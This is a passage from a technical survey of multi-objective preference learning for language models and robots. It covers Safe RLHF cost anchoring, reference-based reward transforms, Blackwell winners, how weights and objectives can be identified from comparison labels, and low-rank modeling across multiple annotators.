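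The model assumes that both kinds of label are equally noisy. If two answers have costs of 2 and 0, annotators who compare them should call the first more harmful 88% of the time. If they do so 95% of the time, no single set of costs fits both kinds of label, and the fitted costs are a compromise between the two.

With a zero in place, the developer can ask for the most helpful answers whose cost is at most zero. This rule needs no exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, and halving every cost leaves the set of safe answers unchanged. The rule still depends on a value judgment, which is made in the instructions that define "safe". Among answers that meet the limit, differences in safety don't affect the choice.

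It is difficult to guarantee in training that every answer is safe, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. An acceptable average can still include serious failures. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Adding a margin can make the constraint stricter. The training procedure penalizes cost with a multiplier that rises when the average is too high and falls when it is low enough.

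After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53% to 2.5% on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues compared the first round with training that used seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with very high or very low weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In principle, the right fixed weight leads to the same optimum as a constraint on the average, so the adaptive multiplier's advantage probably comes from finding that weight and adjusting it during training.

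Both kinds of safety label contributed. Using an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less. Without the safe/unsafe labels, the method has no zero point for adjusting the multiplier, so it reduces to a fixed weighted sum.

Later work kept the separate models. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides a larger dataset, including answers that annotators judged both on separate objectives and overall. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same anchored cost and defines an answer as safe exactly when its cost is at most zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. *ORPG* (2026) uses reward and cost models like those in Safe RLHF, but centers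 their scores within each group of answers and weights them 1:1. Centering removes the zero point that the extra labels supplied, so the scores show which answers in the group are safer, but not whether any of them is safe.

### Comparing with a reference answer

A real answer can serve as the zero in place of an imaginary one. Wang and colleagues call an answer good on an objective if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. For harmlessness, the reference might be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They combine the objectives with

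$$u(x,y)=\sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Both rewards contain the same unknown constant, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on one objective, so the sum of the terms is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. If the judgments on different objectives are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, this product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on all of them.

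Separate labels cannot establish this independence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being good on each of two objectives, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0% to 50%, and is 25% if the two are independent.

The transformation favors answers that do similarly well on both objectives. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each objective, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw reward differences from the reference add up to the same total. The products of the win rates are 81% and about 45%, so the transformed reward favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

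The transformation also limits the benefit of improving an answer that is already good. Suppose two answers beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At a standard setting of the penalty for diverging from the original model, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01.

A reference fixes the zero, but someone has to choose it, and the choice affects the trade-off. Among our three answers, whichever one is the reference on both objectives has the highest product. When B is the reference, for example, its product is 25%, compared with 20% for A and for C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference takes over the role of the weights, because a lower reference on one objective is easier to satisfy and training then concentrates on the other.

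Label noise still affects the ranking too. If B is the reference and safety labels are twice as noisy, A's chance of beating B on safety rises from 27% to 38%. This raises A's product to 28%, so A overtakes B although no answer has changed.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums, counting how often an answer beat the original model's median reward on both objectives. The transformed rewards did better, and the advantage was largest when training moved the model far from its starting point. In that case, part of the gain came from less exploitation of errors in the reward models rather than from better balance between the objectives. But the transformed rewards also did better when they were used to pick the best of several generated answers, which involves little such exploitation.

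In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference reward without applying the logarithm made no difference, as expected from the algebra for weighted sums. Applying the logarithm without a reference gave worse results than using raw rewards, because the transformation then depended on an arbitrary zero point.

### Win probabilities instead of rewards

Another approach uses win probabilities instead of rewards. The probability that one option is preferred to another on a given objective already has a fixed scale, with 50% as an even match, and unlimited labels identify it without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for choosing between options directly from these probabilities.

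The designer first specifies a target set, the combinations of win probabilities that count as acceptable. For a self-driving car, the target might be to win at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed. The method then looks for an option, or a random mixture of options, that meets the target against every rival. If none does, it picks the one that comes closest in its worst matchup. In symbols, with *P*(π, π′) for the list of win probabilities of mixture π against mixture π′ and *S* for the target set, the choice is

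$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \mathrm{distance}\big(P(\pi,\pi'),S\big).$$

Bhatia and colleagues call π* the Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell, who studied games with several kinds of payoff. With a single objective and a target of 50%, the Blackwell winner is a mixture that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. They prove that for any weighted sum of win probabilities, some target set gives the same result. However, some Blackwell winners are not the clear winner under any weights.

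However, mixtures can produce odd results. Suppose the target for A, B and C is to win 40% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety. B wins 27% against A on helpfulness, so it falls 13 percentage points short. A coin flip between A and C wins at least 31% on each objective against any rival, so it falls at most 9 points short and is the Blackwell winner. The user would then get the dangerous answer half the time and a refusal otherwise. Mixing may suit a car that alternates between driving styles, but it is hard to defend when each answer can do harm.

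Win probabilities still depend on both the size of a difference and the noise in judging it. A beats C on safety 12% of the time, far below the target. If safety labels were four times as noisy, A would win 38% of the time and almost meet the target. A target set is therefore a standard for how people vote, and it may be looser on objectives that they judge less reliably.

With *d* options and *k* objectives, about *d*²*k*/ε² comparisons are enough to bring the worst-case distance within ε of the best achievable, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bhatia and colleagues also prove that nearly this many are necessary when the target is 50% on every objective and the sample is large enough. The method doesn't assume that the result for one pair can be inferred from comparisons with other options, so it must estimate every pair separately, which is feasible for five driving policies but not for all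 possible answers from a chatbot.

The researchers tested the method on simulated driving. Fifty online workers compared five policies, both overall and on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk. One policy won overall and under all nine sets of weights they tried. Two target sets, chosen before the data came in, instead produced two mixtures of policies. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred one of the mixtures to the overall favorite, but 71% preferred the favorite to the other mixture.

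The successful mixture had a one-sided p-value of 0.03. Doubling that to account for testing two mixtures gives 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so this is suggestive evidence from a small sample. The result also shows how much depends on the target set, which the designer has to choose.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to language models in *Back to Blackwell*. Searching over all possible rivals is impractical for such models, so they penalize rivals that differ too much from a reference model. For each prompt, their algorithm, PROSPER, finds the objective on which the model does worst and trains the model to improve on it. Picking out the worst objective makes sense because all the win probabilities are on the same scale, unlike rewards with arbitrary zeros. With an AI judge supplying the comparisons, PROSPER outperformed the other methods they tested on instruction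 following and general chat.

### Keeping feedback streams separate

A developer can also let users choose the trade-off by offering them several trained models. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots. Each annotator has a different priority, such as speed or low energy use, and the system trains a separate reward model on each annotator's labels. It then trains six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards, with weights that don't come from feedback. Each user picks the policy that suits them best, which supplies the judgment about trade-offs that the separate labels lack.

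Unknown units matter less for this approach, but they can make the six policies cover the front unevenly. If one reward is half its true size, evenly spaced weights favor the other objective, and too many policies may end up near that objective's end of the front. LEMUR adjusts the weights during training to spread the policies out, but this step made no clear difference on the one task where the researchers tested it.

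The main experiments used two scripted annotators on four tasks: landing a spacecraft, making two kinds of robot run, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Of the methods that learned from feedback, LEMUR came closest to a version trained on the true rewards. Two baselines made little progress. One pooled all the labels into one reward model, and the other trained one policy on the average of the separate rewards. The comparison favors LEMUR, however, because LEMUR had six policies and each annotator's score came from whichever scored best for that annotator, while each of these baselines had only one policy.

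A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, which also trained six policies but pooled the labels into one reward model. Adikari and colleagues measured hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60% larger on one of the running tasks, and the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three tasks. On that running task, LEMUR's learned rewards also matched the true order of individual steps much better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.51 for PbMORL. On the other running task, the correlations were nearly equal at 0.71 and 0.70.

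Further tests used the second running task. LEMUR still worked reasonably well when up to 15% of labels were flipped, and 260 labels per annotator were enough to learn adequate policies. It also performed close to the true-reward version with three or four annotators. When two annotators had strongly opposed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it kept over 90% of that version's advantage over random behavior.

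In most of these experiments, each scripted annotator's weights varied slightly from one comparison to the next, and the system was given those weights, which ordinary labels don't include. Without them, LEMUR still learned useful compromises, but results were somewhat worse and more variable. In a human trial, two of the researchers each gave 200 labels in under half an hour, one preferring fast running and the other calm movement. The system learned a policy that balanced the two preferences, but people unfamiliar with the task might label less consistently.

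Adikari and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with a rule that gives more weight to whichever annotator is worse off, and it performed about as well. But this rule depends on the zero point of each annotator's learned reward, which is unknown. Adding a constant to one annotator's reward can change who counts as worse off without changing the probability of any label.

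## One overall label from one annotator

An annotator who gives a single verdict with every objective in mind must combine the objectives somehow. The simplest model is a weighted sum with fixed weights. With *k* objectives, the Bradley-Terry model then gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y_1)-r_j(x,y_2)\big)\Big).$$

Overall labels identify the weights if the developer already knows each answer's reward on every objective. If the developer knows neither the rewards nor the weights, the labels identify only the weighted sum of the rewards.

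### Known scores, unknown weights

Developers can measure some objectives directly, such as the duration and cost of a journey. Suppose they also know the helpfulness and safety of our four answers, and the annotator gives helpfulness a weight of 0.75 and safety a weight of 0.25. A, B, C and D then have overall rewards of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 2. The annotator prefers A to B and D to A 62% of the time each, which corresponds to an overall reward difference of 0.5 in each pair.

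A is 1 ahead of B on helpfulness and 1 behind on safety. D matches A on helpfulness and is 2 ahead on safety. The two label rates therefore give two equations:

$$w_1-w_2=0.5,\qquad 2w_2=0.5.$$

The second gives a safety weight of 0.25, and the first then gives a helpfulness weight of 0.75. The other pairs provide a check. With these weights, D should beat C 82% of the time, so a very different observed rate would be evidence against the weighted sum or the logistic curve.

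Labels on A, B and C alone would determine only the difference between the two weights, relative to the noise, because every step from A to C loses as much helpfulness as it gains in safety. An annotator who cares only about helpfulness but is twice as noisy would choose between these three answers at the same rates. D distinguishes the two annotators, because the one who cares only about helpfulness sees no difference between D and A and picks each half the time.

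In general, with *k* objectives, there must be *k* comparisons whose score differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Drago and colleagues call this the usual full-rank condition for identifying a linear reward. The comparisons can come from different prompts if the annotator uses the same weights for all of them. But if two objectives always rise and fall together in the data, no number of labels can separate their weights.

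Estimating the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, with the score differences as inputs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the maximum likelihood estimate (the one that makes the observed labels most probable) converges when the reward is linear. In our example, a thousand labels on each of the two pairs would give standard errors of about 0.07 for the helpfulness weight and 0.03 for the safety weight. Zhu and colleagues also show that training a policy on the maximum likelihood reward can fail even when the estimate converges, and that a deliberately pessimistic estimate does better if the data cover the relevant options well enough.

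Noise is less of a problem here than with per-objective labels. If the annotator were twice as noisy, the fitted weights would be 0.375 and 0.125, still in a ratio of three to one. Scaling them to sum to one restores 0.75 and 0.25.

If the known scores come from reward models trained on per-objective labels, the fitted weights also correct for the arbitrary units. For example, if noise has halved all the safety rewards, fitting to the overall labels gives weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and every answer still gets the correct overall reward. A dataset with both kinds of label, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, can therefore in principle identify an annotator's trade-off.

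### Finding the weights with few questions

A developer who can choose the comparisons may need very few of them. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that must learn how much a particular user cares about each objective. The system is given a model of its environment and every policy's score on each objective. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a way of getting to the airport. The user compares two policies and, without random noise, names the better one if the gap in overall value exceeds a small threshold ε and otherwise answers "indistinguishable".

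A noiseless annotator's choices normally reveal only how the annotator ranks the options. Shao and colleagues overcome this limit by mixing policies with a "do nothing" option that scores zero on every objective. Their examples include a chatbot, where doing nothing means giving no answer, and coffee, where it means water and mixing means diluting the coffee.

We can adapt their method to our answers. The annotator first says that A is better than C. The developer then asks the annotator to choose between C and a gamble that gives A with probability α and a blank answer otherwise. To this annotator, A is worth 1.5, C is worth 0.5 and a blank answer is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 1.5α. Suppose the annotator cannot distinguish values within 0.05 of each other.

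| Chance of A in the gamble | Value of the gamble | Value of C | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Prefers the gamble |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | Prefers C |
| 3/8 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | Prefers the gamble |
| 5/16 | 0.46875 | 0.5 | Indistinguishable |

After five questions, the developer concludes that C is worth about 5/16 as much as A. Since A scores 2 on helpfulness alone and C scores 2 on safety alone, the safety weight is about 5/16 of the helpfulness weight. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are about 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.24 for safety.

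With more objectives, the method needs a set of policies whose scores span everything achievable. The algorithm first asks the user to compare the best policy for each objective, to find a benchmark that the user values highly. The scores of these policies can be linearly dependent even when other policies would span the space, so the algorithm then adds policies one at a time, choosing each to score strongly in a direction that the earlier ones do not cover. A binary search like the one above gives each policy's value relative to the benchmark, and solving a set of linear equations gives the weights.

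Shao and colleagues prove that about *k* log(*k*/ε) questions are enough, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. The logarithm depends on answers having no random noise, so that each one halves the remaining range. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator near indifference answers almost at random, so each halving would take many labels.

The resulting policy is guaranteed to fall short of the user's best by at most an amount proportional to the cube root of ε, so making the user eight times more discerning halves this bound. In the basic version, the constant in the bound can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. A second version avoids this growth but needs a tuning parameter. Whether the cube root can be improved is an open question.

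The overall size of the weights affects only which differences the user can notice, not which policy is best, so two users with the same priorities may need different numbers of questions.

People would struggle to compare policies written as long lists of situations and actions. The researchers therefore show how to represent each policy by at most *k* + 1 possible outcomes with their probabilities, chosen so that their average scores exactly match the policy's. For example, a driver might compare a road that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway that always takes an hour. A random sample of outcomes could instead miss rare events such as crashes, which a safety-minded user most needs to know about. The method assumes that people value a gamble at its average reward, so someone who dislikes risk would appear to have different weights from their true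 ones.

### Unknown scores and the remixing argument

Now suppose that the developer has only the overall labels. Collect the rewards of an answer on the *k* objectives into a vector **r**, and the weights into a vector **w**. Take any invertible *k* × *k* matrix **M**, meaning one whose effect can be undone. Replace the objectives with the mixtures **Mr**, and the weights with the transposed inverse of **M** times **w**. The overall reward does not change:

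$$\big(\mathbf{M}^{-\top}\mathbf{w}\big)^{\top}\big(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{r}\big)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{M}^{-1}\mathbf{M}\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}.$$

The probability of each label depends only on differences in overall reward, so the labels can't distinguish the two explanations. For example, suppose the first new objective is the average of helpfulness and safety, and the second is helpfulness itself. Equal weights on these two objectives produce the same overall rewards as weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on safety.

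| Answer | Original helpfulness and safety | Remixed objectives | Overall reward in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |

Both explanations fit the labels, but the first weights the objectives three to one and the second weights them equally, so the labels do not show whether the annotator favors one objective. They do not identify the Pareto front either. None of A, B and C dominates another under the original objectives, but under the remixed objectives A dominates B and B dominates C. A developer who believed the second explanation would never offer C, although it is the best of the three for a user who cares mainly about safety.

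The ambiguity extends beyond linear mixtures. A developer could make the number of commas in an answer the first objective, give it a weight of one half, and define the second objective so that the weighted sum equals the overall reward. This pair would fit the labels equally well, as would a single objective equal to the overall reward, or ten objectives with the right weighted sum. Labels from one annotator with fixed weights can therefore identify only the overall reward, not how many objectives contribute to it.

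Assuming more structure in the model does not necessarily help separate the objectives from their weights. Suppose each objective is a linear function of features that the developer can count, such as correct facts and safety warnings. The developer can learn from overall labels how much an extra warning adds to the overall reward, say 0.1. But the warning might add 0.4 to a safety objective with a weight of 0.25, or 0.2 to one with a weight of 0.5. Even a developer who knows that warnings affect only safety learns just the product of the warning's effect on safety and the weight on safety.

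The weighted sum determines which answer this annotator likes best, so it is enough for a developer who only wants to please them. The developer needs more than the sum to change the trade-off for another user, put a limit on one objective or explain why an answer won.

### A claimed recovery of several objectives

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, nevertheless claim to recover several objectives from overall labels by inferring "latent, vector-valued reward functions" from noisy comparisons of behavior. They assume that the annotator adds up the objectives using a single set of weights and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The differences in reward between the compared behaviors must also be bounded and span all *d* objectives.

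Under these assumptions, they state that about *d* log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons recover the weights to within a constant times ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. They state the same rate for approximating the Pareto front. They also state a lower bound of order *d*/ε², which would mean that no method could succeed with far fewer comparisons.

The remixing example meets all of these assumptions. Each version has one set of positive weights, and its reward differences span two dimensions. The two versions predict identical labels but have different Pareto fronts, so no method can recover the separate rewards or the front from such labels alone.

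The proofs avoid this obstacle by assuming the rewards are known. Cherukuri and Lala run a logistic regression on the reward differences for each objective, so only the weights are left to estimate. Their algorithm also takes the environment as input, including its reward on every objective. The result therefore applies to the case of known scores, where the spanning condition is enough to identify the weights.

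With known rewards, however, finding the Pareto front requires no preference labels. The lower-bound proof shows this by comparing two worlds with the same *d* behaviors, each of which scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the others. In one world the annotator cares only about the first objective, and in the other the weights are tilted slightly towards the second. The front is the same in both, so an algorithm could list it without asking the annotator anything. The lower bound is on the number of labels needed to tell the two sets of weights apart.

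The proof of the upper bound also has a gap. Its first step requires about *d*/ε′² labels to bring the error in the regression's loss, its measure of fit, below ε′. Its second step converts this into an error of about √ε′ in the weights. Reaching an error of ε in the weights therefore requires ε′ to be about ε², which takes about *d*/ε⁴ labels rather than the stated *d*/ε². Halving the error would then take 16 times as many labels rather than four. The stated dependence on ε is still plausible, because standard large-sample theory for logistic regression gives the fourfold increase when the comparisons are well spread.

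The experiments are consistent with recovering weights for known objectives. In one, a simulated thermostat had three temperatures, three actions and two objectives, energy efficiency and comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. In a comparison over ten runs, the average total error in the weights was 0.136 for the full method and 0.139 for plain logistic regression.

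The full method differed mainly in producing several policies instead of one. It estimates the weights repeatedly on different subsets of the labels, treats the spread of these estimates as a range of acceptable trade-offs, and finds the best policy for weights drawn from that range. But a single set of weights generated all the labels, so the spread reflects uncertainty about that set rather than a variety of preferences. With unlimited labels, the spread would shrink to a single point. A developer who wants policies for other trade-offs can choose other weights directly, since the rewards are known.

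### Telling the annotator which weights to use

The developer can also fix the weights and learn the rewards. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) gives the annotator two clips of behavior and a set of weights, and asks which clip is better under those weights. The reward model outputs one number per objective, and training fits the weighted sums to the labels. The researchers then train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the trade-off without retraining.

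Known weights rule out remixing if the developer uses enough different sets of them. Suppose the annotator compares A and B twice, first with weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on safety, then with the two weights swapped. A wins 62% of the time under the first weights and 38% under the second, which correspond to overall differences of 0.5 and −0.5. Writing *h* for A's lead on helpfulness and *s* for its lead on safety,

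$$0.75h+0.25s=0.5,\qquad 0.25h+0.75s=-0.5.$$

The solution is *h* = 1 and *s* = −1, the true differences. With *k* objectives, the developer needs *k* linearly independent sets of weights, just as they needed *k* independent score differences when the scores were known. Repeating one set of weights would still give only one sum.

The sets of weights can be as simple as all the weight on one objective at a time, which gives per-objective labels. Mu and colleagues prove that these labels are enough to find any Pareto front, including points that no weighted sum would select. Labels given under mixed weights add information about the exchange rate between objectives, which per-objective labels lack. This rate depends on the annotator, who must decide what counts as one unit of each objective before "equal weight" has any meaning.

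Varying the weights can even replace noise as a source of information about the size of differences. An annotator who never errs prefers A to B when the weight on helpfulness is above one half, and B to A when it is below. The switch at one half shows that A's lead on helpfulness is as large as its deficit on safety. Error-free labels under a single set of weights could not show this.

However, Mu and colleagues assume an annotator who can compare any two clips under any weights, and whose answers are transitive and stable over time. Few people could say how their judgment should change when the weight on safety rises from 0.3 to 0.4. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) favors comparisons over scores because numbers are an unnatural way to express preferences. Drago and colleagues object that the annotator must be able to put numbers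 on the objectives before combining them. In their view, the given weights supply "the exact information that comparisons alone cannot reveal", but place an extra burden on the annotator.

The remixing problem can return if the annotator only partly follows the instructions. Suppose the annotator always moves the instructed weights halfway towards equal weights, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.3. The labels would then perfectly fit a "helpfulness" reward that is three quarters helpfulness and one quarter safety, and a "safety" reward with the opposite mixture. A, which has a true safety of 0, would get a safety reward of 0.5, and no one could detect the mistake from the labels.

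The experiments do not test whether people can follow such instructions, because a program gave all the labels. It computed the weighted sum of the true rewards for each clip and picked the clip with the higher total. In each round of feedback, it judged 300 pairs of clips under each of 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 labels. Mu and colleagues compared their method with the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards. Their method's average performance across weights was similar on three standard tasks, one of which had six objectives, and better on simulated energy storage and highway driving. The program's labels contained no information beyond the true rewards, so any advantage must come from the learned rewards being easier to train on.

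The trade-off can also be described to the annotator in words instead of numbers. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, use a language model as the annotator for a simulated road junction. In one test, the instruction was to reduce environmental impact while losing little or no traffic throughput. The model assesses both stretches of traffic in a pair on every objective, then either gives the pair one overall label or marks it as unsure. The researchers discard the unsure pairs. They argue that stating the trade-off reduces inconsistency, because annotators otherwise apply implicit weights that vary between annotators and over time.

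But the developer cannot learn from a verbal instruction which numerical weights the model applies. Zhao and colleagues learn one overall reward for each stated trade-off, and the remixing argument applies to each one. A city that wanted a different balance between throughput and emissions would have to write a new instruction and collect new labels.

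## Many annotators: counting the objectives they share

One annotator's overall labels fit any number of objectives, as long as the weighted sum stays the same. Labels from several people contain more information if the developer records who gave each one. When everyone judges by the same objectives but weighs them differently, unlimited labels show how many objectives it takes to explain the choices, but not which objectives they are.

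### Counting by rank

Suppose Maya, Noah and Omar each compare our four answers many times. All three judge by helpfulness and safety. Maya gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, Noah 0.5 and 0.5, and Omar 0.25 and 0.75. From each person's win rate on a pair, we can work out the difference between the overall rewards that person assigns to the two answers. We can put these differences in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair.

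| Annotator | A against B | D against A | D against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Noah | 0 (50%) | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |
| Omar | −0.5 (38%) | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 (62%) |

Noah's row is the average of Maya's and Omar's, so we could rebuild it from those two. We could not rebuild Omar's row from Maya's alone, because neither is a multiple of the other. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which we can rebuild every row by multiplying rows by numbers and adding the results. This table has rank two. Counting columns instead of rows always gives the same number. Here, the last column equals the middle column plus twice the first, so the first two columns are enough to rebuild all three.

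The rank is two because there are two objectives. The three pairs differ by 1, 0 and 2 on helpfulness and by −1, 2 and 0 on safety, and each annotator's row is a weighted sum of these two lists. In general, let **W** hold the weights of *n* annotators on *k* objectives, and let **Δ** hold the differences on each objective for *m* pairs. The table of overall reward differences is then

$$\mathbf{L}=\mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\Delta}.$$

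Every row of **L** is a weighted sum of the *k* rows of **Δ**, so its rank is at most *k*.

A fourth annotator, Priya, could show that two objectives are not enough. Suppose Priya's differences are 1, 1 and 1. The comparisons with D would require weights of 0.5 on both helpfulness and safety, but those weights would make Priya indifferent between A and B. Adding Priya's row raises the rank to three, so Priya must also care about something else.

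Unlimited labels identify every cell of the table and therefore its rank, but the rank is only a lower bound on the number of objectives. Suppose all the annotators also care about clarity, and each gives it half the weight they give safety. Safety and clarity then affect the labels only through one fixed combination, safety plus half of clarity, so the rank stays at two. Two objectives also count as one if their differences are proportional across the pairs. Three annotators can reveal at most three objectives, however many labels they give.

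If everyone weighs the objectives in the same proportions, the rank is one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies this case, with a single shared reward and a weight for each expert, which is negative if the expert tends to pick the worse option. Labels identify the reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor, which can be negative. Flipping the signs of the reward and every weight changes no label. We can therefore divide the experts into two opposing camps, but we need other information to know which camp to trust.

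### Errors in the count

This count works even if some annotators are less careful than others. Noise shrinks all the differences in an annotator's row by the same positive factor, which does not change the rank.

The shape of the noise matters more. Suppose two annotators share a single objective, but the second weighs it twice as heavily as the first. On two pairs of answers, the true differences are 0.5 and 1 for the first annotator and 1 and 2 for the second, so the matrix with one row per annotator has rank one. If their random errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first chooses the better answer 69% and 84% of the time, and the second 84% and 98%. An analyst who assumes the logistic curve would estimate the differences as 0.81 and 1.67 for the first annotator and 1.67 and 3.76 for the second. These rows are not multiples of each other, so the analyst counts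 a second objective that does not exist.

Annotators must also judge some of the same pairs. If every prompt has one pair and only one person judges it, a single objective always fits. We can give everyone a weight of 1 and set the objective's difference on each pair to whatever its only judge's labels imply. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn shared rewards from tables like ours and note that most available datasets lack this overlap. In PRISM, for example, participants had their own conversations, so Shenfeld's team added labels from AI models playing different people, which gave them 50 judgments per prompt.

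With limited data, random error makes every row slightly different, and the rank comes out as large as the table allows. Analysts then use singular value decomposition, which splits a table into layers of rank one and orders them by size. A sharp drop in size suggests where the shared objectives end and the noise begins. On the expanded PRISM data, Shenfeld and colleagues found this drop at about six layers, and using more than six shared rewards improved predictions only slightly. This is evidence of about six noticeable directions of disagreement among simulated judges, though noise could hide weaker ones. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) show in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* that more objectives also require more labels in a model that predicts people's preferences from traits such as age and education.

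### The same table from different objectives

Knowing that there are two objectives does not tell us that they are helpfulness and safety. We can replace them with their sum and their difference. Writing *h* and *s* for an answer's helpfulness and safety,

$$w_h h+w_s s=\frac{w_h+w_s}{2}(h+s)+\frac{w_h-w_s}{2}(h-s).$$

| Annotator | Weights on helpfulness and safety | Weights on sum and difference |
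|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| Noah | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Omar | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, −0.25 |

Both sets of weights produce the same table of reward differences. With the original objectives, all three people want both helpfulness and safety, in different proportions. With the new ones, they agree completely about one objective, but Maya wants more of the other, Omar wants less of it and Noah doesn't care about it.

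Remixing changes the Pareto front, as it does with a single annotator. If a higher difference counts as better, A joins D on the front, even though D is as helpful as A and safer.

The remixing argument from the previous section works here with any invertible matrix, as long as we use the same matrix for every annotator. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and stabilize training by penalizing large weights. The penalty depends only on the length of each person's weight vector. Replacing helpfulness and safety with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, leaves that length unchanged, so the penalty does not favor either pair of objectives.

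Still, knowing which annotator gave each label rules out many pairs of objectives. With one annotator, we could make comma counting an objective and define a second objective to cancel its effect. With Maya and Omar's labels, that no longer works unless comma counts are a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. In any pair that fits the table, both objectives must be weighted sums of the true ones. The labels therefore identify the family of rewards that people could form by weighting the true objectives. A developer can look for a new user's reward within this family, which takes far fewer labels than starting from scratch.

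### Non-negative weights and anchors

A developer who requires non-negative weights can rule out the sum and difference, but not every mixture of helpfulness and safety. Omar's weight on the difference is negative, and reversing the sign of the difference makes Maya's weight negative instead. But if we use Maya's overall reward as one objective and Omar's as the other, Maya has weights of 1 and 0, Omar has 0 and 1, and Noah has 0.5 and 0.5. These weights are non-negative and sum to one, although each objective is a three-to-one mixture of helpfulness and safety.

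The candidate objectives can also be more extreme than the true ones. For example, one could be twice helpfulness minus safety, and the other twice safety minus helpfulness. Maya's weights on them would be about 0.58 and 0.42, and Omar's would be the reverse. With two objectives, requiring non-negative weights means only that everyone's tastes must lie between the two candidates.

A stronger assumption is that each objective has at least one annotator who cares only about it. The most extreme annotators' rewards would then be the objectives, apart from their units. This assumption is false in our example, where it would lead us to mistake Maya's mixture for helpfulness and Omar's for safety. With only two objectives, we couldn't detect the mistake from the labels.

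Named anchor examples help more. Suppose the developer knows that D and A differ only in safety, and that D and C differ only in helpfulness. This rules out the sum and difference of safety and helpfulness as the two objectives, because D and A differ in both the sum and the difference. In general, one such pair for each objective rules out every remix except a change of units. Knowing how much safer D is than A also fixes the unit of safety. But somebody must judge that D and A are equally helpful, so the anchors amount to a few per-objective labels.

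*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses anchors to remove a different ambiguity. Its model gives each answer an average reward and a spread, but pairwise labels again don't determine the zero or the unit of the reward scale. Extra labels on single answers give the probability that an answer's reward exceeds each of two thresholds, and these two probabilities identify the answer's average reward and spread.

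Some objectives can also be separated because people differ in which qualities they care about at all. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) assumes that certain legitimate qualities affect everyone's judgment, and that no irrelevant quality does. Under further technical assumptions, the legitimate qualities can be separated as a group from the irrelevant ones, but within that group they are identified only up to an invertible transformation, so the remixing problem remains.

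### Low-rank reward modeling

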